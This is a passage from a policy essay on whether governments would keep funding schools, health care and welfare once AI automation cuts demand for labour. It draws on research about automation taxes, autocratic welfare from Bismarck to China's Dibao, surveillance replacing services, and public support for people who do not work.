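*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason to think that owners might benefit if they all automated fewer jobs. In its model, several firms sell the same product and each decides how many jobs to automate. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, and each automated task reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. A firm with many competitors counts the $70 saving but ignores the $35 loss, because almost all of it falls on rivals. If each further task is harder to automate, firms will automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their joint profits, leaving both owners and workers worse off. An agreement among owners to automate less would not solve this, because each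 would gain by breaking it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task would make firms choose the level of automation that is best for them jointly. In the example, this tax would be nearly $35. A basic income would not correct the problem in this model, because a firm's customers would receive it however many jobs the firm automated. A tax on profits would not either, because it would take the same share of a firm's profits whatever the firm decided.

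No firm would share its profits voluntarily. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and seven firms divide the sales equally, a firm that gave its workers $1 would get back about 7 cents. If the state taxed all seven firms and gave the money to workers, together the firms would recover 50 cents of each dollar. These results assume that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the excess automation shrinks.

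The two models differ on whether owners would benefit from limiting automation, but in both, owners as a group lose by paying people to buy their products. Individual owners may still gain if others pay most of the tax. The wish to keep customers is therefore likely to divide owners, and it gives them no shared reason to support ordinary people.

It also favors cash over services. In Saint-Paul's model, there are no schools or hospitals, and people stop acquiring skills once AI is in use. A furniture maker benefits when the state gives a family $1,000, but he benefits from a free $1,000 operation only if the family would otherwise have paid for it and can now spend the money on other things. Drug companies and sellers of teaching software would prefer the state to buy their products, and would lobby for that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending automation tax revenue on retraining,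 but this helps firms only if the retrained workers find paid jobs.

### When machines still need some people

While automation is incomplete, owners of AI can still gain from other people's skills. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which workers whom AI can replace earn less but keep working, moving into tasks that AI does not do. Building AI also takes engineers and researchers who could be productive elsewhere. A government in such an economy would still have an economic reason to fund schools, though perhaps to teach different subjects.

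Employers may also want people who can take over when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm that must decide how much work to leave to AI and how much to give to people, who are less productive than AI, to keep them in practice. Skills can fade quickly without practice. The paper cites a study of experienced doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, in which the rate at which they found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

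The value of keeping trained people as a backup depends mainly on how often the AI fails. If a doctor's unaided work is worth $200 an hour and the AI is unavailable 1% of the time, keeping the doctor ready is worth about $2 an hour. The firm also risks losing its investment if the people it trains go to work for another employer, as Victorian manufacturers feared when they declined to found schools.

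Competition for staff can give firms another reason to maintain skills, since workers prefer jobs in which they learn. But Singh and colleagues find that this competition can shift a firm's investment from its least skilled workers to those already close to the AI's level. Neither reason would give firms much reason to fund mass schooling, since a hospital might want a few doctors who can work without AI but would not need everyone in the city educated.

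### Funding skills under uncertainty or by mistake

A government cannot know whether today's six-year-olds will find work when they grow up. The school year in the earlier example costs $12,000 and would bring in extra tax with a present value of $16,500 if the pupil later worked. On revenue alone, that year is worth funding only if the pupil has at least a 73% chance of working. For a student about to start a career, the extra tax is worth about $22,000, so the required chance falls to 55%. A government that cared only about revenue might therefore stop funding young children's schooling first, even if it thought they would probably find jobs.

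This calculation leaves out how hard it would be to reverse a decision to close schools. A government that keeps schools open wastes money if the jobs disappear, but one that closes them and then needs workers must rebuild the schools and teach adults who never learned to read. That risk is a reason to keep teaching basic skills even when the odds of employment are below 73%. It is a weaker reason to keep training people for a particular occupation, which adults can often learn later.

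Governments may also keep paying for skills because they misjudge what the skills will be worth. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education planner who divides a fixed amount of student time between two skills. AI makes one of them, such as routine coding, easier to teach, but also lowers its wages by doing the work more cheaply than people. A planner who relies on current wages sees only that teaching has improved and gives coding more time, while one who foresaw the fall in wages would give it less. The gap between their choices widens as AI advances.

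Peterson tested the central assumption with a pilot survey of 20 educators, who rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills. He compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace those skills at work, and found a moderate correlation (0.377 on a scale from −1 to 1). Because the sample was so small and the model's ranking was a forecast rather than a measure of actual job losses, the result shows only that the assumption is plausible.

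The model also assumes that wages stay positive and does not cover how large the education budget should be. But outdated wage data could mislead finance ministries in a similar way. Estimates of what schooling adds to earnings are based on people who left school years ago, so officials might keep seeing good returns for some time after new graduates stopped getting them.

People can also give up on a skill too early. Carvalho describes a student who reads that an AI system that once beat half of the entrants in coding competitions now beats 85%, and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the next group of programmers will be weaker, and employers will have more reason to use AI even if it has not improved. Officials who were too optimistic about a skill would eventually see their mistake in new wage data. Excessive pessimism is harder to correct, because a country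 that stops teaching a skill soon has few people left who could show that employers still want it.

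## Authoritarian governments that spend on services to keep order

Like owners of capital, rulers who feared disorder have paid for schools and clinics for selfish reasons, including in some countries with hardly any factories. Some used schools to shape behavior (the control motive), and others used services to win acceptance of their rule (the legitimacy motive). Neither motive depends on demand for the recipients' labor, so both could outlast that demand unless AI gave rulers a cheaper way to keep order.

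### Schools built after rebellions

After a series of peasant revolts, Frederick II of Prussia approved plans for rural schools in 1754, and in 1763 he decreed compulsory schooling. Prussian education reformers advised him that persuasion worked better than force, because pupils who came to believe obedience was right would keep obeying when nobody could compel them.

Civil wars seem to have led other governments to expand schooling. Of 40 countries in Europe and Latin America with enrollment records between 1828 and 2015, 12 had a civil war under a nondemocratic regime. Just before these wars, an average of 20% of children aged 5–14 attended primary school. Within 20 years, the wars had raised enrollment by an estimated 11.2 percentage points relative to the trend in countries without a civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, which suggests that governments were responding to disorder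 in particular. But countries at war often went through other upheavals at the same time, and enrollment depends on parents' decisions as well as on what the state provides.

The evidence from Chile is more direct. In 1859 radical liberals in the northern mining province of Atacama led a popular revolt, demanding a weaker presidency and lower taxes on copper and silver exports. They outnumbered the government's troops by four to one at first, and lost only after several months. The government then took control of primary schooling, which it had left to municipalities, and expanded it most in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians in Santiago argued that schools would improve the moral character of the poor and so prevent another war.

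A government that funds schools to keep order wants children to attend, follow rules and respect authority, and may not mind if they learn little arithmetic. Nineteenth-century states dictated the curriculum, chose the textbooks, checked teachers' morals and sent inspectors. They generally expected poor children to leave after primary school. The desire for order could therefore keep elementary schools open in an AI-rich state, but it gives a ruler little reason to fund universities and almost none to fund hospitals.

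A ruler who funds schools to keep order also has a reason to replace them if something else instructs children more reliably. Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that fear of disorder drove the spread of mass education. Matus, in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, a review of the book, accepts much of this but objects that Paglayan neglects teachers and pupils, who often resisted what ministers wanted. Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary, for instance, became a means of cultural revival. An AI tutor that talked to every child at home could repeat the official lesson without deviating from it. But it would be worse at teaching children to turn up every morning and obey a timetable among other children, habits that reformers thought as important as the lessons.

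### What it takes for a ruler to give way

The standard analysis of the legitimacy motive comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A ruler who faces discontent can ignore it and risk a revolt, repress it, or concede something people want, such as schools, clinics or pensions. In a simplified version, he provides services if

C < pL and C < R

where C is the cost of the services, R is the cost of repression, L is what he would lose in a revolt, and p is the chance of a revolt if he does nothing. Suppose a revolt would cost him $50 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, so that doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 billion. If repression costs $8 billion and services that would keep people quiet cost $6 billion, he will provide the services.

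Services will placate people only if they believe the services will last. Protests are hard to sustain, and a ruler who builds clinics while crowds are in the street may close them after the crowds go home. People who expect this may revolt while they still can. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites have sometimes extended the vote for this reason, since it gave the public lasting power over policy. A ruler unwilling to extend the vote needs some other promise that would be hard to break.

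Chinese county governments seem to respond to threats of this kind even over small requests. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to the websites of 2,103 counties, and about a third replied to an ordinary message. Counties were more likely to reply if the writer mentioned organizing a protest or complaining to higher officials. But replying takes very little effort, and the same threat may not be enough to get a county to build a hospital.

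### Bismarck's insurance laws

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, used repression and concessions together. The Socialist Workers' Party won 9.1% of the vote in 1877, up from the socialists' 3.2% in 1871, and its program called for an end to private property. The Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 banned the party's associations, meetings and newspapers. By the time it lapsed in 1890, courts had sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*.

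When the ban failed to stop the movement, Bismarck added health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. He said openly that he wanted to give people without property a conservative outlook. He later told parliament that even this modest progress would not have happened if nobody had feared the socialists.

The health law covered blue-collar workers outside agriculture. It paid for doctors and medicine, and gave sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, tested whether the law won these workers over. About 35% of them already had insurance through miners' guilds, factory funds and similar schemes, so the law changed much more in some constituencies than in others. Kersting used an 1876 business census to estimate how many people in each place gained insurance,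 and compared changes in the vote over seven elections from 1874 to 1890.

The socialists gained most where the law insured the most new people. A one-standard-deviation difference in new coverage accounts for about 80% of the average rise in the socialist vote between the elections just before and after the reform. Bismarck's allies tended to lose votes in the same places. Socialist candidates quoted his remark to parliament as proof that workers owed the insurance to the socialists, and their supporters ran some of the insurance funds. In 1890 the party won more votes than any other, which helped end Bismarck's career.

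Bismarck may still have reduced the danger of revolution. Kersting finds signs that the party became more moderate after the reform, as its leaders bargained in parliament and its members helped run the new system. By 1914, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in insurance funds, labor courts and similar bodies. The laws gave the opposition a stake in the state but also strengthened it at the polls, so a ruler who mainly feared losing an election would consider them a failure.

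Bismarck's concession was also cheap, and it went to people with jobs. Workers paid two-thirds of the health contributions out of their wages, and employers paid the rest. The law targeted the industrial workers who voted socialist, and it did much less for the poorest. Citizens without jobs would have no wages to contribute, so a ruler would have to pay the whole cost of insuring them. He would do so only if he feared them as much as Bismarck feared a well-organized party.

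### Whom autocracies choose to cover

In *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017), Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen argue that autocrats use pensions to make a lasting commitment to pay the groups whose support they need most. A soldier or civil servant who expects a pension in 20 years has a reason to hope that the government survives to pay it.

Knutsen and Rasmussen tested the argument on 140 countries, with data going back to the 1880s. Autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, and those that had them were less likely to collapse, though some of that link could arise because secure regimes find it easier to introduce pensions. Autocratic programs covered a smaller part of the population. The first pension laws in nondemocracies also covered fewer people than those in democracies, but gave them more generous benefits. If the ruler of an AI-rich state depended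 mainly on the engineers and officers who ran his AI systems, he could keep his regime stable by giving them excellent hospitals and everyone else very little.

Fear of revolution has sometimes led elites to make concessions to more of the population. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) uses Norwegian archives to trace how elites came to see revolution as a real possibility after the Russian Revolution of 1917 and made concessions in response. To compare countries, it treats attendance at the 1919 founding meeting of the Comintern, the Soviet-led alliance of communist parties, as a sign of a credible revolutionary movement. States facing a greater threat expanded their social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades.

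Comparisons of total spending also suggest that services do not depend on elections. In *Social Security and Democracy*, Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2001) compared countries with similar incomes and age structures and found that democracy had little effect on the size of social security budgets. If anything, democracies spent slightly less. In 2004 they reported that other kinds of social spending also differed little. This is good evidence against the view that only voters can make a government spend. But nearly all of the autocracies in such comparisons also needed workers, so we cannot tell from the figures how much they spent to keep order and how much to make workers productive. Equal budgets can also hide the narrower coverage that Knutsen and Rasmussen found.

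Autocracies in the Middle East and North Africa differ widely in how many people their health care and education systems reach. In the late 2000s, 75–90% of people had health insurance in Iran, Tunisia and Algeria, compared with 55% in Egypt and 20–30% in Morocco and Syria, according to *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East*, an Oxford University Press article summarizing Ferdinand Eibl's research. School enrollment grew nearly twice as fast in Tunisia and Iran as in comparable countries in the region.

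Eibl's thesis, *Social dictatorships*, later a book, traces the gap to conditions when each regime took power, using cross-country statistics and detailed studies of Tunisia and Egypt based on archives, newspapers and interviews. Where members of the elite fought and neither side could win outright, each sought allies among workers and the lower middle class, and social programs held these coalitions together. A united elite did not need to win allies by sharing benefits. Deep ethnic or religious divisions also kept coalitions narrow, because leaders could rely on their own community. In Jordan, for example, the state has favored the East Bank population over Palestinians.

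Rulers also needed money to provide services. Egypt's leaders had to satisfy a broad coalition, but conflict with Israel strained the budget, so the services they provided were open to many people but underfunded. They also treated social insurance as a source of funds. Egypt tended to extend coverage to new groups when it was short of foreign currency, because contributions reduced what people spent. This reason for insuring people would disappear if they no longer earned wages. An AI-rich state would be more like the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, which could afford both armies and generous welfare.

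*The Political Economy of the Arab State* (2026) finds that Arab governments have followed sharply different paths since the uprisings that began in 2010. Eibl himself doubts that social programs reliably keep regimes stable, because the programs can create educated groups whose expectations the ruler cannot meet.

### Aid as a means of surveillance

China's minimum income program, Dibao, shows how a government's wish for order can change who receives help. Dibao pays cash to households below a local income threshold, and officials designed it to relieve urban poverty. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that local governments turned it into a way to watch people they regarded as potential troublemakers. The change followed demonstrations in 1999 by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose size had alarmed the Communist Party.

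Vortherms (2022) reviews Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats* and describes its evidence as unusually varied. Pan interviewed more than a hundred officials and recipients in four provinces, surveyed 100 neighborhoods in four cities, ran an experiment on how officials answer requests, and analyzed over a decade of policy documents and a national survey of city residents. People on official lists of potential troublemakers were more likely to receive Dibao than equally poor people who were not. Once enrolled, they had regular contact with officials, who could check on them and remind them what they stood to lose.

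Pan's chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* reports that the aid may not have reduced protest among these groups on average, although it deterred some individuals from specific actions. Poor people who were passed over could see the money going to others no poorer than themselves, and Pan thinks their resentment may cause more discontent than the aid prevents. A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20–30% of entitled households received the benefit.

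In this case the government kept the service but, to maintain order, directed it toward people who might cause trouble and away from others who needed it as much. A quiet, law-abiding person with no job would do badly under such a system.

### How better surveillance could replace services

The Chinese government used the Dibao welfare program to gather information about people. A government that can get this information from cameras and phones may have less need for welfare. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that an uprising needs radicals to organize it and moderates to join. Arresting the radicals would be cheapest, but people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, so the police do not know whom to arrest. In Xu's theory, the ruler therefore pays for services for everyone, which win over the moderates and leave the radicals without followers. Once he can identify the radicals,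 he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

In the earlier example, suppose police and prisons cost $2 billion, and the police find the organizers 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the ruler still faces the expected loss of $10 billion. Repression then costs 2 + 0.6 × 10 = $8 billion, as before. If surveillance allows the police to find the organizers 80% of the time, the cost falls to $4 billion, and repression becomes cheaper than the $6 billion of services. The table shows the effects of this and some other changes, in billions of dollars.

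| | Doing nothing | Repression | Services | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police find organizers 40% of the time | 10 | 8 | 6 | Services |
| Police find organizers 80% of the time | 10 | 4 | 6 | Repression |
| Police find organizers 80% of the time, and the ruler has four times as much to lose | 40 | 10 | 6 | Services |
| Police find organizers 80% of the time, and AI halves the cost of services | 10 | 4 | 3 | Services |
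| Police find organizers 40% of the time, but armed drones cut the chance of revolt to 5% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Doing nothing |

AI could push a ruler toward or away from providing services. Better surveillance and automated force favor repression or neglect. But AI would also make him richer, and a richer ruler loses more when surveillance misses somebody. In the example, with four times as much at stake, he would choose repression only if the police found the organizers more than 90% of the time. Cheaper services would also help people, since he could keep them content for less. The example assumes that services work perfectly, but Bismarck's experience suggests that they do not.

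Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police program that linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. Xu compared spending in those prefectures' counties with spending in other counties between 1994 and 2007. For a second comparison, Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 and data on street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts had installed in three waves by 2012.

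Counties with the new systems spent more on public security and detained more activists. They also provided less welfare, invested less in agriculture and supplied fewer other public goods than they would have otherwise. In later work, Xu (2023) finds that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics. Xu argues that it can spread quickly because people hardly notice it and so do little to resist it.

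These findings are the most worrying in this literature for the claim that fear of revolt would protect services, but they support only a narrow conclusion. The study compares counties with one another, so it does not imply that total provision fell. During these years, China abolished fees for nine years of rural schooling and extended basic health insurance to most of the countryside. County officials also had tight budgets, and they could put money saved on welfare into projects that advanced their careers. Xu limits the theory to dictatorships that do not live on resource income, partly because richer ones can afford to buy more support. A state made rich by AI might be able to pay for both surveillance and health care.

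However, Xu's rulers want order partly because protests interrupt economic growth, from which they take a share. A ruler whose income came from guarded data centers would lose little if protesters closed the shops. He might put up with more unrest before paying for either repression or services.

### Whether people without jobs would still be a threat

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would keep rulers providing services once AI had given them better tools for repression. They add that a ruler who fears revolt still has no economic reason to invest in his people, so he would provide services only while he was afraid.

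Services have often outlasted the fear of unrest that led governments to provide them. Some of the differences in social policy that Rasmussen and Knutsen trace to fear of revolution lasted for decades. Eibl finds that deep and lasting cuts were rare in the Middle East, even during market reforms, and that spending tended to return to its earlier path. People who lose a benefit are usually angrier than people who never had one, and those who work in a service defend it. But the people who defended these programs could strike, riot or refuse orders. If AI removed those powers, the survival of services in the past would be a poor guide to whether they would continue.

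Repression also has drawbacks that better technology would not remove. Mass violence can provoke a wider revolt, bring foreign sanctions and split the ruling group, according to research that Xu cites. Such violence also damages production, although an AI-rich ruler would have less reason to care about that. Surveillance lets him avoid mass violence by quietly arresting a few people. But the more people he arrests, the more carefully others will hide their opinions, and a surveillance system that learns from what people say and do may become less accurate. Whether it does depends on how much it can infer from behavior that people cannot easily disguise.

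A ruler may also fear his own colleagues more than the public, and drones do not protect him from the general who commands them or the company that maintains their software. In Eibl's account, this kind of rivalry led Middle Eastern elites to seek popular support. It would also give someone in an AI-rich state a reason to promise the public better schools and hospitals, as long as their support is useful. Workers and the lower middle class could fill a ministry or stop a railway for the faction that won them over, but people with no role in the economy or the army might have little to offer either side.

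A dictator's powerful allies can also want less spending. Data on 148 countries between 1972 and 2015 suggest that dictators who depend on large banks for money tend to cut broad welfare programs because these backers prefer it. AI companies that financed a government could demand the same cuts.

Mass unemployment might make revolt more likely. Xu's theory assumes that radicals are few. Locking up a few thousand organizers is cheap, but if losing their livelihoods turned a third of the population against the government, arrests would cost far more and universal services would again be the cheaper choice. People without jobs also have more time to protest and no wages to lose. But they could not strike, and they would lack the workplaces, unions and insurance funds through which German socialists organized. A government that acted early could probably prevent unrest with a modest income and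 a basic clinic, but if it waited until the population became dangerous, services might no longer satisfy people.

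## Why retirees, disabled people and others who do not work are provided for

Democracies spend heavily on people who neither work nor threaten to rebel. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), Matt Bruenig, an American writer on welfare policy, takes this as a sign that rich countries already know how to deal with mass unemployment. He notes that market economies pay people either for working or for owning capital, but a small minority owns most of the capital and many people cannot work at any given time. Americans go from having a job to having none more than 60 million times a year. The established remedy is to raise taxes to fund unemployment benefits, child allowances, schools and health care that do not depend on having a job. Bruenig thinks this would work just as well if AI caused the unemployment, and that more productive technology would make it easier.

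*We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in The Argument, which also published Bruenig's, gives two reasons why automation might make it easier to provide for people who do not work. Governments limit benefits partly because resources are scarce and partly because voters worry that benefits discourage work. Automation would make resources less scarce, and voters would have less reason to worry about discouraging work that employers no longer want.

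Both essays are persuasive about what a state could afford. But most people who don't work today have worked, expect to work, or live with someone who works. Whether states would do as much for healthy adults who never work depends on why they support the people who don't work today.

### Spending on people outside work

In 2023 the average OECD country spent 9.4% of GDP on pensions and other support for older people and survivors, or about 21% of all government spending, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. Sickness and disability benefits took another 5.9% of GDP and unemployment benefits 1.6%, according to the OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*. The total is about 17% of GDP, well above what governments spend on health care and education together. (Some of the sickness money goes to employees who are off work for a short time.)

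Most of this support is cash rather than health care or education, but older people also receive a large share of medical care. In the United States, people over 65 were 17% of the population in 2020 but accounted for 37% of personal health spending, according to CMS's *U.S. Personal Health Care Spending By Age and Sex*. HHS's *National Health Expenditure (NHE) Fact Sheet* puts this spending at $22,356 per older person, more than five times the amount per child. These figures include private spending, but Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, pays for much of it. A hip replacement for an 80-year-old will never pay for itself in taxes, so the productivist motive cannot explain why governments fund it.

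The number of older people is also growing. OECD countries had 22 people over 65 for every 100 of working age in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and will have 52 in 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* projects that public pension spending will rise much more slowly, from 8.8% of GDP to 10.0%. Governments have limited the increase by raising retirement ages and reducing future pensions relative to wages. Denmark, for example, will raise its retirement age to 70 in 2040. Health spending is under similar pressure. The OECD's *Assessment and policy recommendations for healthy ageing and community care* projects that public health spending will reach 8.6% of GDP by 2040, 1.8 percentage points more than in 2018.

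### Older people's votes

The demographer Samuel Preston pointed out in 1984 that poverty had fallen among older Americans since about 1970 but had risen among children. Most people in both groups do not work, but a government interested only in future workers would have favored the children. Preston's explanation was partly political. Unlike children, older people can and do vote. Working-age adults, who will never be children again, also have a personal reason to support pensions, which help their parents and will help them in their own old age.

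The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that public pensions helped create this political power. In the early 1950s, before Social Security (the American public pension) became generous, older Americans were less active in politics than younger ones. The pension gave them an income, free time and something to defend, and they became the most active age group. When politicians proposed cuts in the early 1980s, older people wrote to Congress in large numbers. Poorer retirees, who depended most on the pension, were especially active on this issue, although poor people are usually less active in politics than rich people.

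Healthy adults without work would also have votes and free time, and could outvote everyone else if they were a majority. But Campbell contrasts retirees with recipients of cash welfare, who received small, stigmatized benefits and took little part in politics. Adults without work would be more likely to resemble retirees if they had a decent income before they had to campaign for one.

### Contributions, insurance and family ties

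Many retirees feel that they have paid for their pensions, though their contributions often did not cover the full amount. The OECD notes that when governments expanded pensions in the 1960s and 1970s, a growing workforce allowed them to pay retirees more than their contributions were worth. Even so, the belief matters politically. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, writes in *On AI* (2026) that Franklin Roosevelt built Social Security on a "compact of contribution". Roosevelt thought taxpayers would keep supporting the program if they believed that recipients had done their part as far as they were able.

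If past work is the main reason for public generosity, that generosity would protect a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI after thirty years of paying taxes, but not her grandson, who might never have a job. Support could then hold up during the first wave of unemployment and weaken a generation later.

People also support pensions and disability benefits because they may need them themselves. Suppose one adult in ten receives $30,000 a year and the other nine share the cost equally, paying about $3,300 each. A taxpayer with a one-in-ten chance of needing the benefit next year would break even on average, and would gladly pay if he disliked risk. Someone with no chance of needing it would lose $3,300. Fear of AI could therefore increase support for benefits while most workers still thought they might lose their jobs. Once it was clear who owned the machines and who had no work, the owners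 would have no reason to buy this insurance.

Family ties make taxpayers more generous too. In the discussion under Kulveit's blog post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), one reader asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that people who do contribute care about relatives who do not. Taxpayers have had parents and were once children themselves, so this explains much of the support for schools and pensions. It would also help a jobless adult whose sister was a surgeon. But if joblessness ran in families, with a few households owning most of the capital and the rest having neither jobs nor shares, fewer taxpayers would have relatives who needed support.

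### Pity, and who counts as unable to work

Disabled people may have paid little tax and may never pay much, and many have no family able to support them. Pity for people who cannot work is the most natural explanation for the help they get, but governments have not always shown it. The Nazi state killed disabled people it regarded as a burden.

States also differ widely over whom they consider unable to work. Norway spends nearly six times as large a share of GDP on sickness and disability as Ireland, and the OECD finds that differences in health cannot explain such gaps. The gaps may come from different eligibility rules, disability benefits that are more generous than unemployment benefits, and the use of disability programs as a way out of the labor market. Some governments have thus already used these programs to support people who might have worked if employers had wanted them.

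An AI-rich state could support many more people in the way states now support disabled people, by treating the lack of any employer as a kind of incapacity. But people are unlikely to pity a healthy 25-year-old who plays football all day as much as someone with multiple sclerosis, even if neither could find a job.

### Five grounds for deserving help

The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot combined several of these explanations in a 2000 study of deservingness, the public's judgment of who should receive help and why. He identified five criteria: how far people are responsible for their situation (control), whether they seem grateful and cooperative (attitude), what they have given or may give in the future (reciprocity), whether others see them as "one of us" (identity), and how badly off they are (need). In his Dutch survey, control mattered most. His later work found that people across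 Europe tend to see older people as most deserving, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants.

The table scores how strong a claim different people might have under each criterion. The scores are rough estimates, not survey results.

| Criterion | Retiree | Disabled person | Healthy adult who has never worked, today | The same adult when hardly anyone can find work |
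|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Strong | Strong, if others believe the disability is real | Weak | Strong |
| Attitude | Usually strong | Usually strong | Depends on looking for work | Depends on what else he does |
| Reciprocity | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Weak |
| Identity | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Stronger, as more voters are in the same position |
| Need | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Strong |

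Mass joblessness would remove the most common objection to helping healthy adults, that they could find a job if they tried, but it would not give them a record of contribution. They might still get more public support than the unemployed do now, since the public seems to care more about whether people are responsible for needing help than about whether they have contributed. However, van Oorschot surveyed people who lived in an economy with jobs, and people who had never known one might weigh these criteria differently.

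### Work requirements for health care

Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, gives some idea of how governments treat healthy adults who seem able to work. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to introduce a work requirement for some of them. To keep their coverage, people aged 30–49 had to work 20 hours a week, take part in "community engagement" activities or qualify for an exemption. By April 2019, when a federal judge suspended the policy, 18,000 people had lost their insurance.

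Sommers and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, surveyed 2,706 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states in late 2019 and compared their answers with surveys from 2016 and 2018. The state's Medicaid work requirement had reduced access to health care but had not achieved its goal of raising employment, according to Harvard's summary, *Arkansas Medicaid work requirement policy failed, study finds*. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from national survey data. The share of people without insurance rose by an estimated 4.4 percentage points in the affected age group, and by 7.4 points among those below the poverty line. The estimated 0.7-point fall in employment was too small to distinguish from no change.

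An earlier survey by Sommers's team found that more than 95% of those subject to the policy already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many of the 18,000 probably lost their coverage because they had not reported their hours correctly. A rule meant for people who refuse to work can take health care away from people who do work or have a good reason not to.

The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a conservative think tank, argues that work requirements make Medicaid more affordable and reserve it for the most vulnerable patients. In July 2025, Congress voted to extend the requirements nationwide from January 2027, although the federal government can give individual states more time. Most adults aged 19–64 who qualify through Medicaid's expansion to more low-income people will have to spend 80 hours a month working, studying, volunteering or doing similar activities. The law exempts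 disabled and pregnant people, among others, and gives states $200 million to carry it out, according to Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025).

Supporters of such rules want to push people into jobs and get recipients to give something in return for help. If employers stopped hiring, pushing people toward jobs would make no sense, but the public might still want something in return. Under the American law, an adult whom no employer wanted could already meet that demand and keep his insurance by volunteering or studying for 80 hours a month, if he could find a suitable place and keep up with the paperwork.

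### Cuts to unemployment and disability benefits

Other rich countries are also becoming stricter with adults of working age. In an OECD survey about savings planned for 2025 and 2026, many governments reported tighter eligibility rules or lower benefits. Slovakia used to pay the unemployed 50% of their former earnings throughout the benefit period, but from the fourth month it will now lower the rate by ten percentage points a month, so that people get only 20% by month six. New Zealand has stopped paying certain benefits to single 18- and 19-year-olds whose parents can support them.

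The economic rationale for these cuts is that more generous unemployment benefits lead people to stay unemployed longer. A 2026 analysis of 57 studies, cited by the OECD, found a moderate effect. This effect would matter much less in an economy with few jobs, so some of the present strictness depends on labor demand and might ease without it.

In 2025 the British government tried to reduce disability spending by tightening the rules for Personal Independence Payment, which helps disabled people with extra living costs whether or not they work, and cutting the health-related part of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. After more than 100 of the government's own MPs threatened to block the bill, ministers first promised to protect existing claimants and then, hours before a vote, dropped the changes to Personal Independence Payment until after a review. The cut to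 Universal Credit remained for most new claimants, whose extra payment falls from the equivalent of €112 a week to €58.

Disabled people had no economic leverage in this dispute, and few of them could have gone on strike. But they had the support of charities that could organize a campaign, a sympathetic public, and MPs who feared losing their seats or disliked the policy. This is good evidence that a parliament can protect people whose labor it does not need.

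But the protection went mainly to people who were already claiming. Pension reforms often follow the same pattern. Italy let two early-retirement programs lapse in its 2026 budget but kept them open to people who had already qualified, and Denmark's higher retirement age will not affect anyone until 2040. Benefits for future claimants are easier to cut because those people do not yet know they will claim and cannot organize. A person who will never work is likely to be a future claimant, so services for adults who do not work could decline from one generation to the next without anyone losing a benefit they already had.

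### Whether mass joblessness would change opinion

Governments have been much more generous when people clearly lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Spending on unemployment rose sharply in many OECD countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and fell afterward. But everyone expected that emergency to end, and governments wanted workers to be ready to return.

The Great Depression lasted longer, and the public demanded jobs. American unemployment reached 24.9% in 1933. According to Sperling, aides told Roosevelt that sending checks to the unemployed could cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising them in public work programs. Roosevelt chose the programs anyway, because he thought Americans wanted above all to work and contribute.

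Recent polling suggests a similar preference. Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, asked Americans how the country should deal with unemployment caused by AI. Bruenig reports that 54% favored creating good jobs and only 17% favored direct income support, while 49% wanted a special tax on those who profit from AI to pay for such programs. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The other 83% might still accept income support if there were no jobs to create, but the poll suggests that politicians would try almost any other policy first.

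A government that wanted to create jobs might well start with schools and hospitals. Sperling proposes paying people to care for others and to help them find opportunities, and wants the government to recognize unpaid care as a contribution. Such a policy would give some people care and others jobs. The state would itself create demand for labor, for as long as voters were willing to pay for it.

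### AI dividends and basic income

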